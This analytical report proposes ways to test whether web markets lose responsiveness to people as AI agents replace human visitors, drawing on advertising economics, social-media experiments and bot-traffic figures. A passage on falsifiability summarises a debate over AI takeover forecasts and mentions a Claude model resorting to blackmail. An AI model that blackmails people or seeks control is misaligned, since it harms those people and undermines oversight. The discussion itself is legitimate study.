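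4. Responsiveness recovers although the visits don't return. *R* might fall from 0.8 to 0.5 as readers leave and then climb back to 0.8 two years later, with the human share of visits still at 0.3. Suppliers would presumably have found another way to learn what people want, perhaps from agents' queries or from subscribers. The reason for the recovery matters, though. If a boycott or a new law forced publishers to pay attention again, losing readers may well have done the damage that the claim predicts. The recovery would then count only against the further idea that such losses are irreversible.

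The four criteria and the formula are this report's own, derived from the attention claim and its main rival. Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor their critics proposed the criteria, and a supporter of the claim might reject some of them. The existing literature does include the demand for thresholds, the suspicion that the decline began before AI, and the question, which Kulveit and colleagues leave open, of how to tell AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

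### Evidence that fits both accounts

A rise in bot traffic alone doesn't count for or against the claim. Suppose a site about boots has 90,000 human visits and 10,000 bot visits a month, and the bot visits then increase to 90,000. The human share falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but the site still has as many readers as before and earns as much from them. The claim and the rival account both allow for readers leaving, and disagree only about what suppliers do next. If readers never left, the claim would be untested, not refuted, because it is about how suppliers respond when readers leave.

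Most statistics on how widely people use AI have the same problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, points out that these figures don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone has AI write their code, for example, they may simply be getting a lot of valuable work done. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given industry.

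Kulveit and colleagues propose many indicators, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular content that people create. These measure how much AI does. One of their political indicators is more useful because it measures how effectively democratic procedures still influence outcomes. *R* measures the equivalent for markets.

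Economic growth can't settle the matter either. Both accounts allow people to get richer, and a boom is about equally likely under each, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion.

A web full of excellent writing also would not refute Kulveit and colleagues. They compare the future of human culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach more people than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish and still have little effect on where society goes. Their forecast is therefore hard to test by looking at how well people are doing, which is a good reason to test whether supply changes when people's wants change.

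### How far one result should change a belief

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 1 between the attention claim and the purchasing-power account. Researchers then find that supply still follows people's wants in the markets that lost the most human visits. The probability of this finding is perhaps 0.2 if the attention claim is true and 0.8 if the purchasing-power account is true.

A likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the purchasing-power account is the only alternative, the ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Multiplying even starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 4 in favour of the attention claim, or a probability of 20%. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour would end at 9 to 4 and still think the claim more likely than not.

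Supporters of the claim might say that it is too early to expect any effect. In the example, this would mean that the probability of a responsive market if the claim is true should have been 0.6, not 0.2. The odds on the claim would then fall only to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

This reply may be correct, but supporters who give it must also accept that findings in the claim's favor are weaker evidence. Under the original numbers, the probability of finding that markets had become unresponsive was 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so that finding would have raised the odds to 4 to 1. If supporters raise the probability of finding responsive markets when the claim is true from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of finding unresponsive ones falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and that finding raises the odds only to 2 to 1.

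The "too early" reply also weakens as tests accumulate. Suppose the probability of finding a responsive market is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. If five yearly tests each found a responsive market, and the tests were independent, even odds on the claim would fall to about 1 to 4. Tests of the same markets are probably not fully independent, which would make the fall smaller. But the 0.6 should shrink each year, because "too early" becomes less believable as time passes, and this would make the fall larger. How quickly the 0.6 should shrink depends on how long suppliers take to change their behaviour.

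These probabilities are invented, and sensible people would choose different ones. The exercise is still useful if both sides write down their numbers before anyone collects the data.

### Are forecasts of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

The "too early" reply resembles one side of a larger dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could contradict. They are criticizing the pair's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI trained by anything like current methods would have alien goals and would kill everyone while pursuing them. The three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company that others have accused of endangering the world.

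Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that predicts something about the systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat existing evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour by chatbots because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally discount the friendliness of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since the coworker might be planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also list bad behaviour, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail, as a sign of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues think blackmail is a very human thing to do. Both theories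 can explain these behaviours, so they don't help much in deciding which theory is right.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, one of several replies to the essay, S.K. argues point by point that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model with bad goals would therefore have had nothing to gain by trying to take over, so the absence of attempts proves little.

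Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum made other objections to Barnett and colleagues' essay. One held that a logical argument about future systems can be sound before there is evidence for it, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable AI, and complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another wanted the essay to answer the best available case for catastrophe rather than the one in the book. A third replied that improving an argument can turn it into a different one, which Yudkowsky and Soares might not accept.

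The third reader's point also applies to the attention claim. If sellers go on serving people, a supporter might retreat to saying that the problem was only ever activity with no person involved. That may be a better claim, but it is a new one, so it needs its own test, and people's confidence in the old claim shouldn't carry over to it.

*Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives a more general reason not to dismiss theories just because nobody can test them yet. For most of the history of atomism, its supporters had to say that atoms were too small to detect. This was a weakness, but it would have been a mistake to put atoms in the same category as the spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualists. The essay also describes the opposite failure, in which defenders of a dubious idea use evasions to hide overwhelming evidence against it. In both cases, it is better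 to ask how strong the evidence is than whether the theory is falsifiable.

The attention claim is hard to test partly because it has no deadline. No finite record could refute the statement that web markets will one day stop responding to people. That statement might be true, but nobody is entitled to much confidence in it while it stays so vague. A testable version would say that *R* falls by at least 0.15 within three years of a market losing half its human visits, which three years of data could refute.

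Barnett and colleagues' charge should have less force against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI strong enough to do so, which leaves no chance for a safe rehearsal. A gradual process has intermediate stages that people can look for. Kulveit and colleagues give up some of this advantage when they warn that the process may cause kinds of harm that people can't easily recognise in advance. A supporter who relies on such harm is no longer defending the attention claim, which concerns ordinary matters such as whether people can find boots that grip.

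Bets would be another way to hold people to their forecasts. Some readers of the forum copy tried to arrange one on AI risk, but winning money is worthless to someone who expects either to be dead or to have limitless wealth. One of them suggested taking $1,000 in 2026 and repaying $2,000 plus interest in 2035 if nothing drastic had happened. A bet about boot reviews needs no such arrangement, because either party could collect after winning.

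### What gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. The paper examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms build up to a collapse. Jedlička finds that both include only feedback that makes things worse, so losing influence in one area leads to losing it in another and nothing counteracts the loss.

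According to Jedlička, people push back because they interpret what is happening to them and then organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. A round of layoffs may prompt pushback whether or not AI caused it, so long as the public believes that it did.

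Jedlička also expects countries and individuals to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and worker protection, China's Communist Party controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent software that seems to limit their choices. Jedlička imagines these groups hardening into political camps.

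If that is right, a single value of *b* for the whole web would be misleading. Losing human visits might damage responsiveness in one country but not in another where the law made agents serve their users. Researchers would need to estimate *b* separately for each country and record who intervened and when.

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. Jedlička describes how expecting a technological upheaval can prompt people to prevent it. For example, the attention claim might alarm regulators, who might then require shopping agents to ignore sellers' fees. If markets stayed responsive as a result, the fair comparison would be with markets where nobody intervened.

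Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to resistance than this criticism suggests, though they may still underestimate how hard people will fight. They discuss oversight laws, taxes on AI and cultural norms against handing over too much, but they expect these to be stopgaps. A country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. The Luddites are also an awkward example, since Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

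Jedlička's alternative is no easier to test. The paper presents it as a way to widen the range of futures people consider, not as a complete predictive model. The paper also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. Ten years of declining responsiveness without unrest would therefore count against neither view.

### When a prediction fails, what was wrong?

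Researchers cannot test the attention claim by itself. They must also assume that they can tell people from bots, that their survey recorded what people really wanted, that suppliers had time to react and that the comparison markets were unaffected. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

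Blaming a side assumption is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers suspected an unseen planet rather than a mistake in the laws, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and named the missing planet Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. Both explanations were legitimate because astronomers could check them with a telescope.

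Supporters of the attention claim can meet the same standard, under which an excuse deserves little weight unless it can be checked. If they say the survey missed what people wanted, someone can run a better survey. If they say the lost readers had sent agents instead, someone can look for the agents' purchases.

We can use probabilities to work out how much a responsive market counts against the attention claim and how much against the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test is too flawed to detect an unresponsive market. A flawed test would report a responsive market with probability 0.8, whichever account is true. A sound test would do so with probability only 0.05 if the attention claim is true. The overall probability of that report if the claim is true is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, the figure used in the odds example.

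The bad result raises the chance that the test was flawed from 20% to 32%, so supporters are right to trust it a little less, but it also lowers the probability of the attention claim from 50% to 20%. To argue that a bad result was 60% likely even if the claim were true, rather than 20%, supporters would have to believe the test had a 73% chance of missing the effect. Anyone who believes that should object before the test begins.

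### What a negative result would mean for the wider argument

A failed prediction about the web should only slightly lower belief in gradual disempowerment as a whole, because the people in the test still have jobs and the wider argument is mostly about a world in which people don't.

Suppose the attention claim has a 60% probability if the wider argument is right and a 40% probability if it is wrong. Suppose also that the web result depends on the wider argument only through the attention claim. If both start at 50%, the result that cut the attention claim to 20% would cut the wider argument to 44%. If the two were more closely linked, with probabilities of 80% and 20% instead of 60% and 40%, the wider argument would fall to 32%. Evidence that web markets had stopped responding would raise belief in the wider argument by the same amounts.

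This result would count most against Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, in which people stay rich but the economy gradually stops following their wishes, because the test would have shown sellers following the wishes of people who had money and had stopped looking. It would barely count against their harsher scenario, in which people can no longer afford necessities.

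## How far advertising had already separated the web from what people want

A market can become less responsive to people only if it was responsive to them before. If advertising had already made human attention a poor signal of what people wanted, losing that attention might do them little harm, or even help them.

### What advertisers pay for

Economists first worked out the problem for television. Suppose 100 people value programme A at $10 each, and 1,000 people value programme B at 10 cents each. A is worth $1,000 to its viewers and B $100. If advertisers pay 5 cents a viewer, A earns $5 and B earns $50, so a channel with room for one programme would show B. If each programme cost $20 to make, nobody would make A, although its viewers value it at fifty times its cost.

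Five cents is a realistic figure. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) puts the price of a 30-second prime-time commercial in the US at about 2 cents per household reached, so two or three commercials would bring in about five cents per household.

*Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (Spence and Owen, 1977) is the classic analysis of this bias. *A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (Cunningham and Alexander, 2002) summarises its argument: the fixed cost of making programmes keeps some off the air even when they are worth more than they cost. Pay television reduces the bias, and an ad-funded monopoly makes it worse. In the example, a pay channel would make A first because it could charge A's viewers $9 each and collect $900.

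This affects responsiveness, or *R*. If twice as many people want programme A, its advertising income doubles. If the same 100 people come to want it twice as much, it still earns $5. Ad-funded suppliers therefore have a reason to follow changes in how many people want something, but not in how badly they want it. For a boot-review site, a mountain rescuer who needs good grip counts as one visit, the same as someone passing time at work.

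Advertisers value some visitors more than others. Anderson and Gabszewicz compare watching a programme to voting for it, except that people who buy a lot and change their minds easily get extra votes. A site about boots funded by advertising would earn more by writing for prosperous weekend walkers than for people who walk to work because they can't afford a car.

Television also had few channels, which made matters worse. Anderson and Gabszewicz describe an audience in which 67% will watch only game shows and the rest only sport. Two competing channels would both show game shows, because half of 67% is slightly more than the 33% who watch sport. A third channel would do better with sport, since a third game show would attract only about 22% of the audience.

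The web has room for far more than three channels, and starting a website is cheap. Programme A would exist if it cost $4 to make. The old theory therefore gives more reason to expect useful pages to be short of money or hard to find than to be missing from the web.

### How large the loss might be

The television example leaves out how advertising prices are set. Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, criticised earlier models for treating both the number of advertisements and the price per viewer as fixed. In their own model, two channels choose how many advertisements to run, knowing that viewers dislike them and may switch over. Such a market can produce too few or too many programmes.

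Suppose 1,000 people watch the only channel, and a second channel would suit half of them better. The better match is worth $50 in total, or an average of 5 cents for each of the 1,000 people. If advertisers pay 12 cents a viewer and the new channel attracts half the audience, it earns $60. It would open even if it cost $55 to run, which is more than the $50 benefit to viewers, because it takes all of its income from the first channel.

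Anderson and Coate also found that for some costs and tastes the market comes close to the best possible outcome, which is a reason not to assume that advertising must have ruined the web. But their standard for the best outcome includes advertisers' gains, and in their main model viewers gain nothing from the advertised products, because sellers charge as much as buyers will pay. A market could do well by this standard without giving viewers much of what they want.

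Charging viewers does not always help them either. Anderson and Coate show that when channels start to charge and the number of programmes stays the same, broadcasters gain while viewers and advertisers lose. A supplier can learn more from subscriptions about how much people care, but it can also take more of their money.

### Search results and advertisers' interests

Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. They pointed out that a search engine selling phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

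Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to its name, which it would not have needed if the search engine had worked properly. The better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want. Brin and Page thought that the market would tolerate subtle bias, because even experts struggle to judge search engines. They wanted a transparent search engine in academic hands, but their own, Google, later became an advertising business.

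*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year on 7,392 searches for product reviews. Most of the search results used affiliate links, which pay a site commission when a reader buys something, although only a small portion of the web's product reviews did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text.

A single year of data can't show whether search had been getting worse for a decade. The result is also hard to explain by the pursuit of attention alone, because affiliate links pay for purchases rather than views. A boot site that works on commission earns money when a reader buys a pair, and it loses little if the boots pinch, unless the reader returns them.

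### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media provides more direct evidence, because researchers can ask people about the posts an algorithm chose for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger. The researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order.

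Overall, people wanted to see the posts the algorithm selected slightly more than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the political posts it selected less than the recent political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. At least for politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted.

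The small overall gain is better evidence for the poor-signal view than the anger is. Twitter had detailed records of what people looked at, and using them barely improved on a list of recent posts. But attention also heavily shaped the list of recent posts. Milli and colleagues note that people may follow accounts because the algorithm showed them, and authors may learn to write what it promotes. The experiment therefore could not show what Twitter would have been like if it had never ranked posts by engagement.

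People's stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted, the new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out posts from the other political side. Hostility towards participants' political opponents stayed about the same.

Newer studies also find a gap between what people want and what engagement-based ranking shows them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement-based one. However, the posts came from feeds that an engagement algorithm had already filtered. Ranking by chosen values might have excluded many of the same posts, so the two methods may agree more than the result suggests.

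Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 young Americans to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants' feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. The researchers had excluded people whose clicks matched their stated wishes, so the study can't show how common it is for the two to differ.

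Removing a distorted signal may not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week field experiment on X (formerly Twitter). Switching users from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching users the other way had no comparable effects, possibly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. If websites behave similarly, pages written to attract clicks could remain after people stop visiting, and losing human attention would reduce the distortion less than the poor-signal view suggests.

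### Products that their own users would rather not have

People may spend hours on a product and still be better off without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and made them slightly happier, by roughly 0.09 standard deviations, although they knew less about the news. Afterwards they used Facebook less and asked for less money to give it up again, so the amounts they first asked for had probably overstated its value to them.

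Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether people would prefer some platforms not to exist. They ran experiments with more than 1,000 US college students and gave them a financial reason to state their true valuations.

1. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Users asked for an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.
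2. They then named a price for leaving if the other participating students at their university were also being paid to leave. The averages fell to $40 and $36, because a platform is worth less when fewer friends use it.
3. Finally, they valued a plan to deactivate every participating student's account, including their own. The average user would now pay $28 to have everyone off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram.

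By the last measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. They stayed mainly for fear of missing out. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, students put a high positive value on them, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result. On average, students put the chance that the mass deactivation would really happen at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued TikTok and Instagram even more negatively. The journal version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), also reports positive value by the standard measure and negative value when the measure includes the harm to people who stay away.

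TikTok would have scored very highly on any measure based on attention. It would also have scored very highly on a measure based on how much each user would have to be paid to quit while others stayed, which is a problem for the purchasing-power account as well. The trap doesn't require advertising. In a separate survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of annually.

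These findings support the idea that people could benefit from a platform losing human attention, but only if many of them left it together. A student who sent an agent to read Instagram for her would still miss out on whatever her friends were doing there. The findings can't be generalized to the whole web, because people are unlikely to feel excluded for not reading pages such as boot reviews.

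### Three problems for a test

If a market already responds poorly to what people want, losing human attention can look harmless. Suppose *R* starts at 0.2 and *b*, the effect of human visits on responsiveness, is 0.6. If the human share of visits falls from 0.9 to 0.4, *R* should fall by 0.3, to −0.1. A negative *R* would mean that suppliers were offering less of whatever people had come to want more. More probably, *R* would stop near zero, so the fall would be at most 0.2, and a noisy survey might miss it.

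To address this, researchers should include markets where *R* starts high. Subscription sites and non-profits are good candidates because they have less reason to maximize clicks. Researchers should also report the fall in *R* as a share of its starting level, because a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 is small in absolute terms but halves the market's responsiveness. If *R* really was close to zero, though, people in that market had little to lose, whatever the value of *b*.

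An old decline is also easy to mistake for a new one. Suppose *R* for ad-funded review sites fell steadily from 0.70 in 2013 to 0.50 in 2023, or 0.02 a year. If *R* is 0.44 in 2026, the old trend explains the entire fall since 2023. If *R* is 0.34, the trend explains 0.06 of the fall and the other 0.10 needs another explanation.

Researchers need a long series of measurements from before 2023, when few people had begun to use chatbots in place of websites. Two early measurements can't show whether the decline was speeding up or slowing down. Archived pages record what sites used to supply, but evidence of what people wanted is harder to find, since it would have to come from old surveys and sales figures rather than click records.

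Comparing ad-funded sites with subscription sites helps to remove causes that affected both. Suppose *R* fell by 0.20 at ad-funded sites between 2023 and 2026, and by 0.05 at subscription sites, a difference of 0.15. If ad-funded sites were already losing an extra 0.02 a year before 2023, that trend would account for 0.06 over the three years, leaving 0.09 unexplained.

The comparison is still imperfect. Sites tend to charge when a small number of people value them highly, so the two groups have different readers and subjects. Some non-profits raise donations through appeals on their own pages, so they depend on human visits almost as much as ad-funded sites do. An ad-funded site that starts charging after its readers leave would switch groups, so researchers should classify each site by how it made money in 2022.

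The hardest problem is that losing attention might improve some markets. Let *F* be the share of a site's income that comes from advertising. The formula for comparing markets then becomes:

*R* = *a* + *fF* + *bH* + *gHF* + *cA* + error

The term *fF* allows ad-funded sites to start from a different level. The effect of human visits is *b* for a site with no advertising and *b* + *g* for one funded entirely by advertising. The attention claim implies that *g* is positive, because ad-funded sites lose income when people stop visiting. If attention was a poor signal, *g* should be negative, because ad-funded sites are losing a misleading guide to what people want.

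Suppose *b* is 0.2 and the human share falls by 0.5. At a fully ad-funded site, *R* then falls by 0.3 if *g* is 0.4 and rises by 0.05 if *g* is −0.3. A study that ignored funding could miss both effects. If *b* were 0.4 in half of all markets and −0.4 in the other half, its average would be zero, the value the purchasing-power account predicts.

The sign also depends on how researchers measure what people want. If they had used engagement, they would have concluded that Twitter's algorithm improved the political posts people saw, but users' own ratings showed the reverse. Researchers could instead give a panel of people a fixed task, such as finding boots for a wide foot for less than $150, and check a month later whether the boots fit. For social networks, they could use Bursztyn and colleagues' question about everyone leaving at once. People's stated wishes are unreliable too, so using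 several measures would be safer.

### The dispute over where the decline began

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the claim that existing systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want. A 2026 essay, which dates the web's decline to well before AI, objects to this claim and questions how anyone established it. The essay also points out that a footnote makes only the weaker claim that "some degree of alignment" exists.

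The essay's evidence comes from American schools, media and government. In 1987, US regulators repealed the Fairness Doctrine, which was meant to keep broadcast coverage of public issues balanced, and the essay argues that news then shifted towards holding an audience. The share of adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. A study of 1,779 policy questions found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. None of this measures the web, and the policy questions date from 1981 to 2002, before social media had much influence. But it does mean that supporters of the argument have to show that the web's starting point was healthy.

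Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They say in a footnote that they don't mean existing systems satisfy people completely or are just. Their argument requires only that these systems are aligned enough with people for AI to weaken that alignment. It also allows for bad incentives that AI would make worse. Companies already make content more addictive by testing different versions on users and tuning recommendations, and AI could find people's weaknesses faster.

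They also argue that even a bad system has something to lose. Customs that ruined the communities practising them tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a custom could become. A website that needs human visitors faces a similar limit, because people will stop coming if it annoys them too much. This is a fair reply to the view that the web has nothing left to lose, although the TikTok experiment suggests that the limit is weak.

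The reply defends the wider argument but makes the attention claim harder to test. If AI strengthens old incentives, the web could get worse while people look at it more than ever. A decline after 2023 would then have at least three possible causes, and each would produce a different pattern.

| Cause of the decline | Ad-funded sites that lost readers | Ad-funded sites that kept readers | Subscription sites that kept readers |
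|---|---|---|---|
| People stopped looking | *R* falls faster than before | *R* follows its old trend | *R* follows its old trend |
| AI pursues advertising income more effectively | *R* falls faster while there are readers left to attract | *R* falls faster than before | Little change |
| The old effects of advertising continue | *R* follows its old trend | *R* follows its old trend | Little change |

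Researchers can't separate the first two causes using the sites in the second column, which they would naturally study first. The ad-funded sites that kept their readers are more informative. If those sites deteriorated just as quickly, Kulveit and colleagues could count this as support for their warning about bad incentives, but it would be evidence against the attention claim.

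## Telling lost human attention apart from the ordinary growth of automation

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, announced that bots had overtaken people online for the first time. The Indian Express (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of web requests and people made 42.5%. This is weak evidence that people have stopped looking at the web, because the figures don't count readers and because automation was growing long before AI agents existed.

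### What the bot count measures

Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* defines the measure as the share of requests for HTML pages, the files that hold a web page's text and layout. Someone who spends twenty minutes reading an article makes one such request, and so does a program that copies it. The count doesn't measure how long people stay on a page or how much money they spend. *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (Thubron, 2026) points out that people still account for most of the time spent watching videos, scrolling through feeds and shopping.

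Human traffic has been growing. Cloudflare (2025) found that internet traffic, excluding bots, peaked at 19% above its January level during 2025. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the network company Fastly saw AI-related bot requests grow by about 30% between January and May 2026. That was 6.5 times as fast as human traffic grew, so human traffic rose by 4% or 5%.

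The bots' share also depends on which requests are counted. It drops to about 35% when Cloudflare counts every kind of request instead of pages alone, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). This is probably because a browser opening a page also fetches its pictures, fonts and scripts, while many bots fetch only the text.

The measured share of bot traffic also depends on where requests are counted. Companies like Cloudflare and Fastly keep copies of pages close to readers, so many requests never reach the website's own server. On Fastly's network, fewer than 9% of human requests reach that server, compared with more than 51% of bot requests. If the same rates applied to Cloudflare's June figures, a publisher that counted requests only at its own server would conclude that about 88% of its traffic came from bots.

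Cloudflare's earlier figures cast doubt on Prince's claim of a "first time". At the start of 2025, people made about 43% of page requests. In early June 2025, bots unrelated to AI led people by 25 percentage points, so people made at most 37.5% of requests. By 2 December, people were back up to 47%. If Cloudflare classified visitors the same way throughout, people had a larger share in June 2026 than a year before. Prince did say that the data were "a bit messy" and that he couldn't date the crossover. Thubron adds that the charts don't go back far, because Cloudflare began classifying the newer types of automated visitor only in 2025.

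Other companies reported bot majorities much earlier. Imperva (2013), which then published its traffic reports under the name Incapsula, recorded 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites over 90 days and attributed 61.5% of them to bots, up from 51% in its 2012 report. The share fell to about 56% in 2014, according to eWeek's *Bad Web Bots Account for One in Three Visitors to Sites*, and by 2015 people were in the majority again, according to BetaNews' *Humans reclaim the web from the bots*. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) reports a bot majority again. The 2025 average for Cloudflare in the table comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

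| Company | Period | Unit | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2012 report | Visits | 51% |
| Imperva | 2013 | Visits | 61.5% |
| Imperva | 2014 | Visits | About 56% |
| Imperva | 2015 | Visits | 48.5% |
| Akamai | 2024 | Web traffic | 42% |
| Imperva | 2024 | Web traffic | 51% |
| Imperva | 2025 | Web traffic | 53% |
| Cloudflare | 2025 average | Page requests | 56.5% |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | Page requests | 57.5% |
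| Cloudflare | June 2026 | All requests | 35.2% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each company sees only its own customers' sites and has its own way of recognising bots. But however they are read, they don't show a sudden break in 2026. In Cloudflare's page count, the June figure is one percentage point above the previous year's average.

Comparing countries by this measure would be even worse. Cloudflare attributes more than 90% of requests from Gibraltar to bots, and about 76% of those from Singapore and from Iran. Thubron says this is because data centres, network routing and privacy tools make automated traffic appear to come from places where its operators don't live.

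### One agent, five thousand visits

In Prince's example, a person looking for a camera might visit five websites, while an AI agent doing the same job might visit 5,000.

Suppose 100 people each want a camera and one sends an agent. The other 99 make 495 visits and the agent makes 5,000, so bots make 91% of the requests. Yet every camera sold goes to a person who wanted one and paid for it. At the same rates, bots would make 57.5% of requests if about one shopper in 740 used an agent.

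If all 100 shoppers sent agents, the human share of requests would be zero, but every purchase would still be for a person. TechSpot (2026) reported that Cloudflare's finance chief has predicted people could become a "rounding error" in web traffic. That could happen even if no shop lost a customer.

The figure of 5,000 visits is an illustration rather than a measurement. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), IBM Research engineer Sandi Besen suggests that a research agent runs about 20 searches for one question. If the camera agent made 20 visits instead of 5,000, bots would make about 4% of requests. The bot share therefore reflects how thorough agents are more than how many people use them.

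The formula for comparing markets has a weakness here, because *H* stood for the human share of visits. In the camera example *H* falls from 1 to 0.09. If *b*, the effect of human visits on responsiveness, were 0.6, the formula would predict a fall in *R* of about 0.55, which is absurd because 99 of 100 shoppers still browse as before. A better *H* is the number of human visits divided by the number before agents arrived. In the example that is 495/500, or 0.99, and the predicted fall in *R* is 0.006. The shares for agents and for activity without a person need a similar change, for instance counting completed tasks instead of requests.

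### Automation that was growing anyway

Most bots do jobs that existed before chatbots. They index pages for search engines, check that websites are working and scan them for security holes. In 2025, search engine crawlers made 40% of the requests from bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, twice as many as AI crawlers. Tools that help marketers improve their search rankings made another 13%. Googlebot, the busiest bot, collects pages both for Google's search index and for training its AI, so nobody outside Google can say how much of its traffic is new automation.

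AI bots averaged 4.2% of page requests over the year, Googlebot 4.5%, and all other bots 47.9%. Even the AI bots mostly gathered training text. Bot visits prompted by someone asking a chatbot a question grew more than fifteenfold in 2025, but training crawlers at their peak made 32 times as many visits.

None of this meets the strict definition of activity without a person, since a company pays for each crawler and uses what it collects. Redundant crawling comes closest. According to PPC Land (2026), Cloudflare estimates that more than half of legitimate bots' crawling re-fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Nobody needs the extra copies, although the crawler's owner pays to collect them and the publisher pays to serve them.

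Incapsula thought that much of the drop in bot traffic in 2014 might come from the decline of RSS readers, programs that fetch new articles from sites a person has chosen to follow. Google had shut down its own reader in July 2013. The bot share may therefore have fallen because people lost a tool for reading the web, and a new reading tool could just as easily raise it.

Other old automation affects what people see and pay. For well over a decade, software has auctioned advertising space in the fraction of a second before a page loads, without anyone choosing the advertisement. Shops use repricing software to follow their rivals' prices. In 2011, two such programs on Amazon each set the price of a biology textbook about flies as a multiple of the other's, and pushed it above $23 million. That price had nothing to do with what anybody wanted, even though practically every shopper on Amazon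 was then a person. A similarly absurd price in 2027 would therefore not by itself point to lost human attention.

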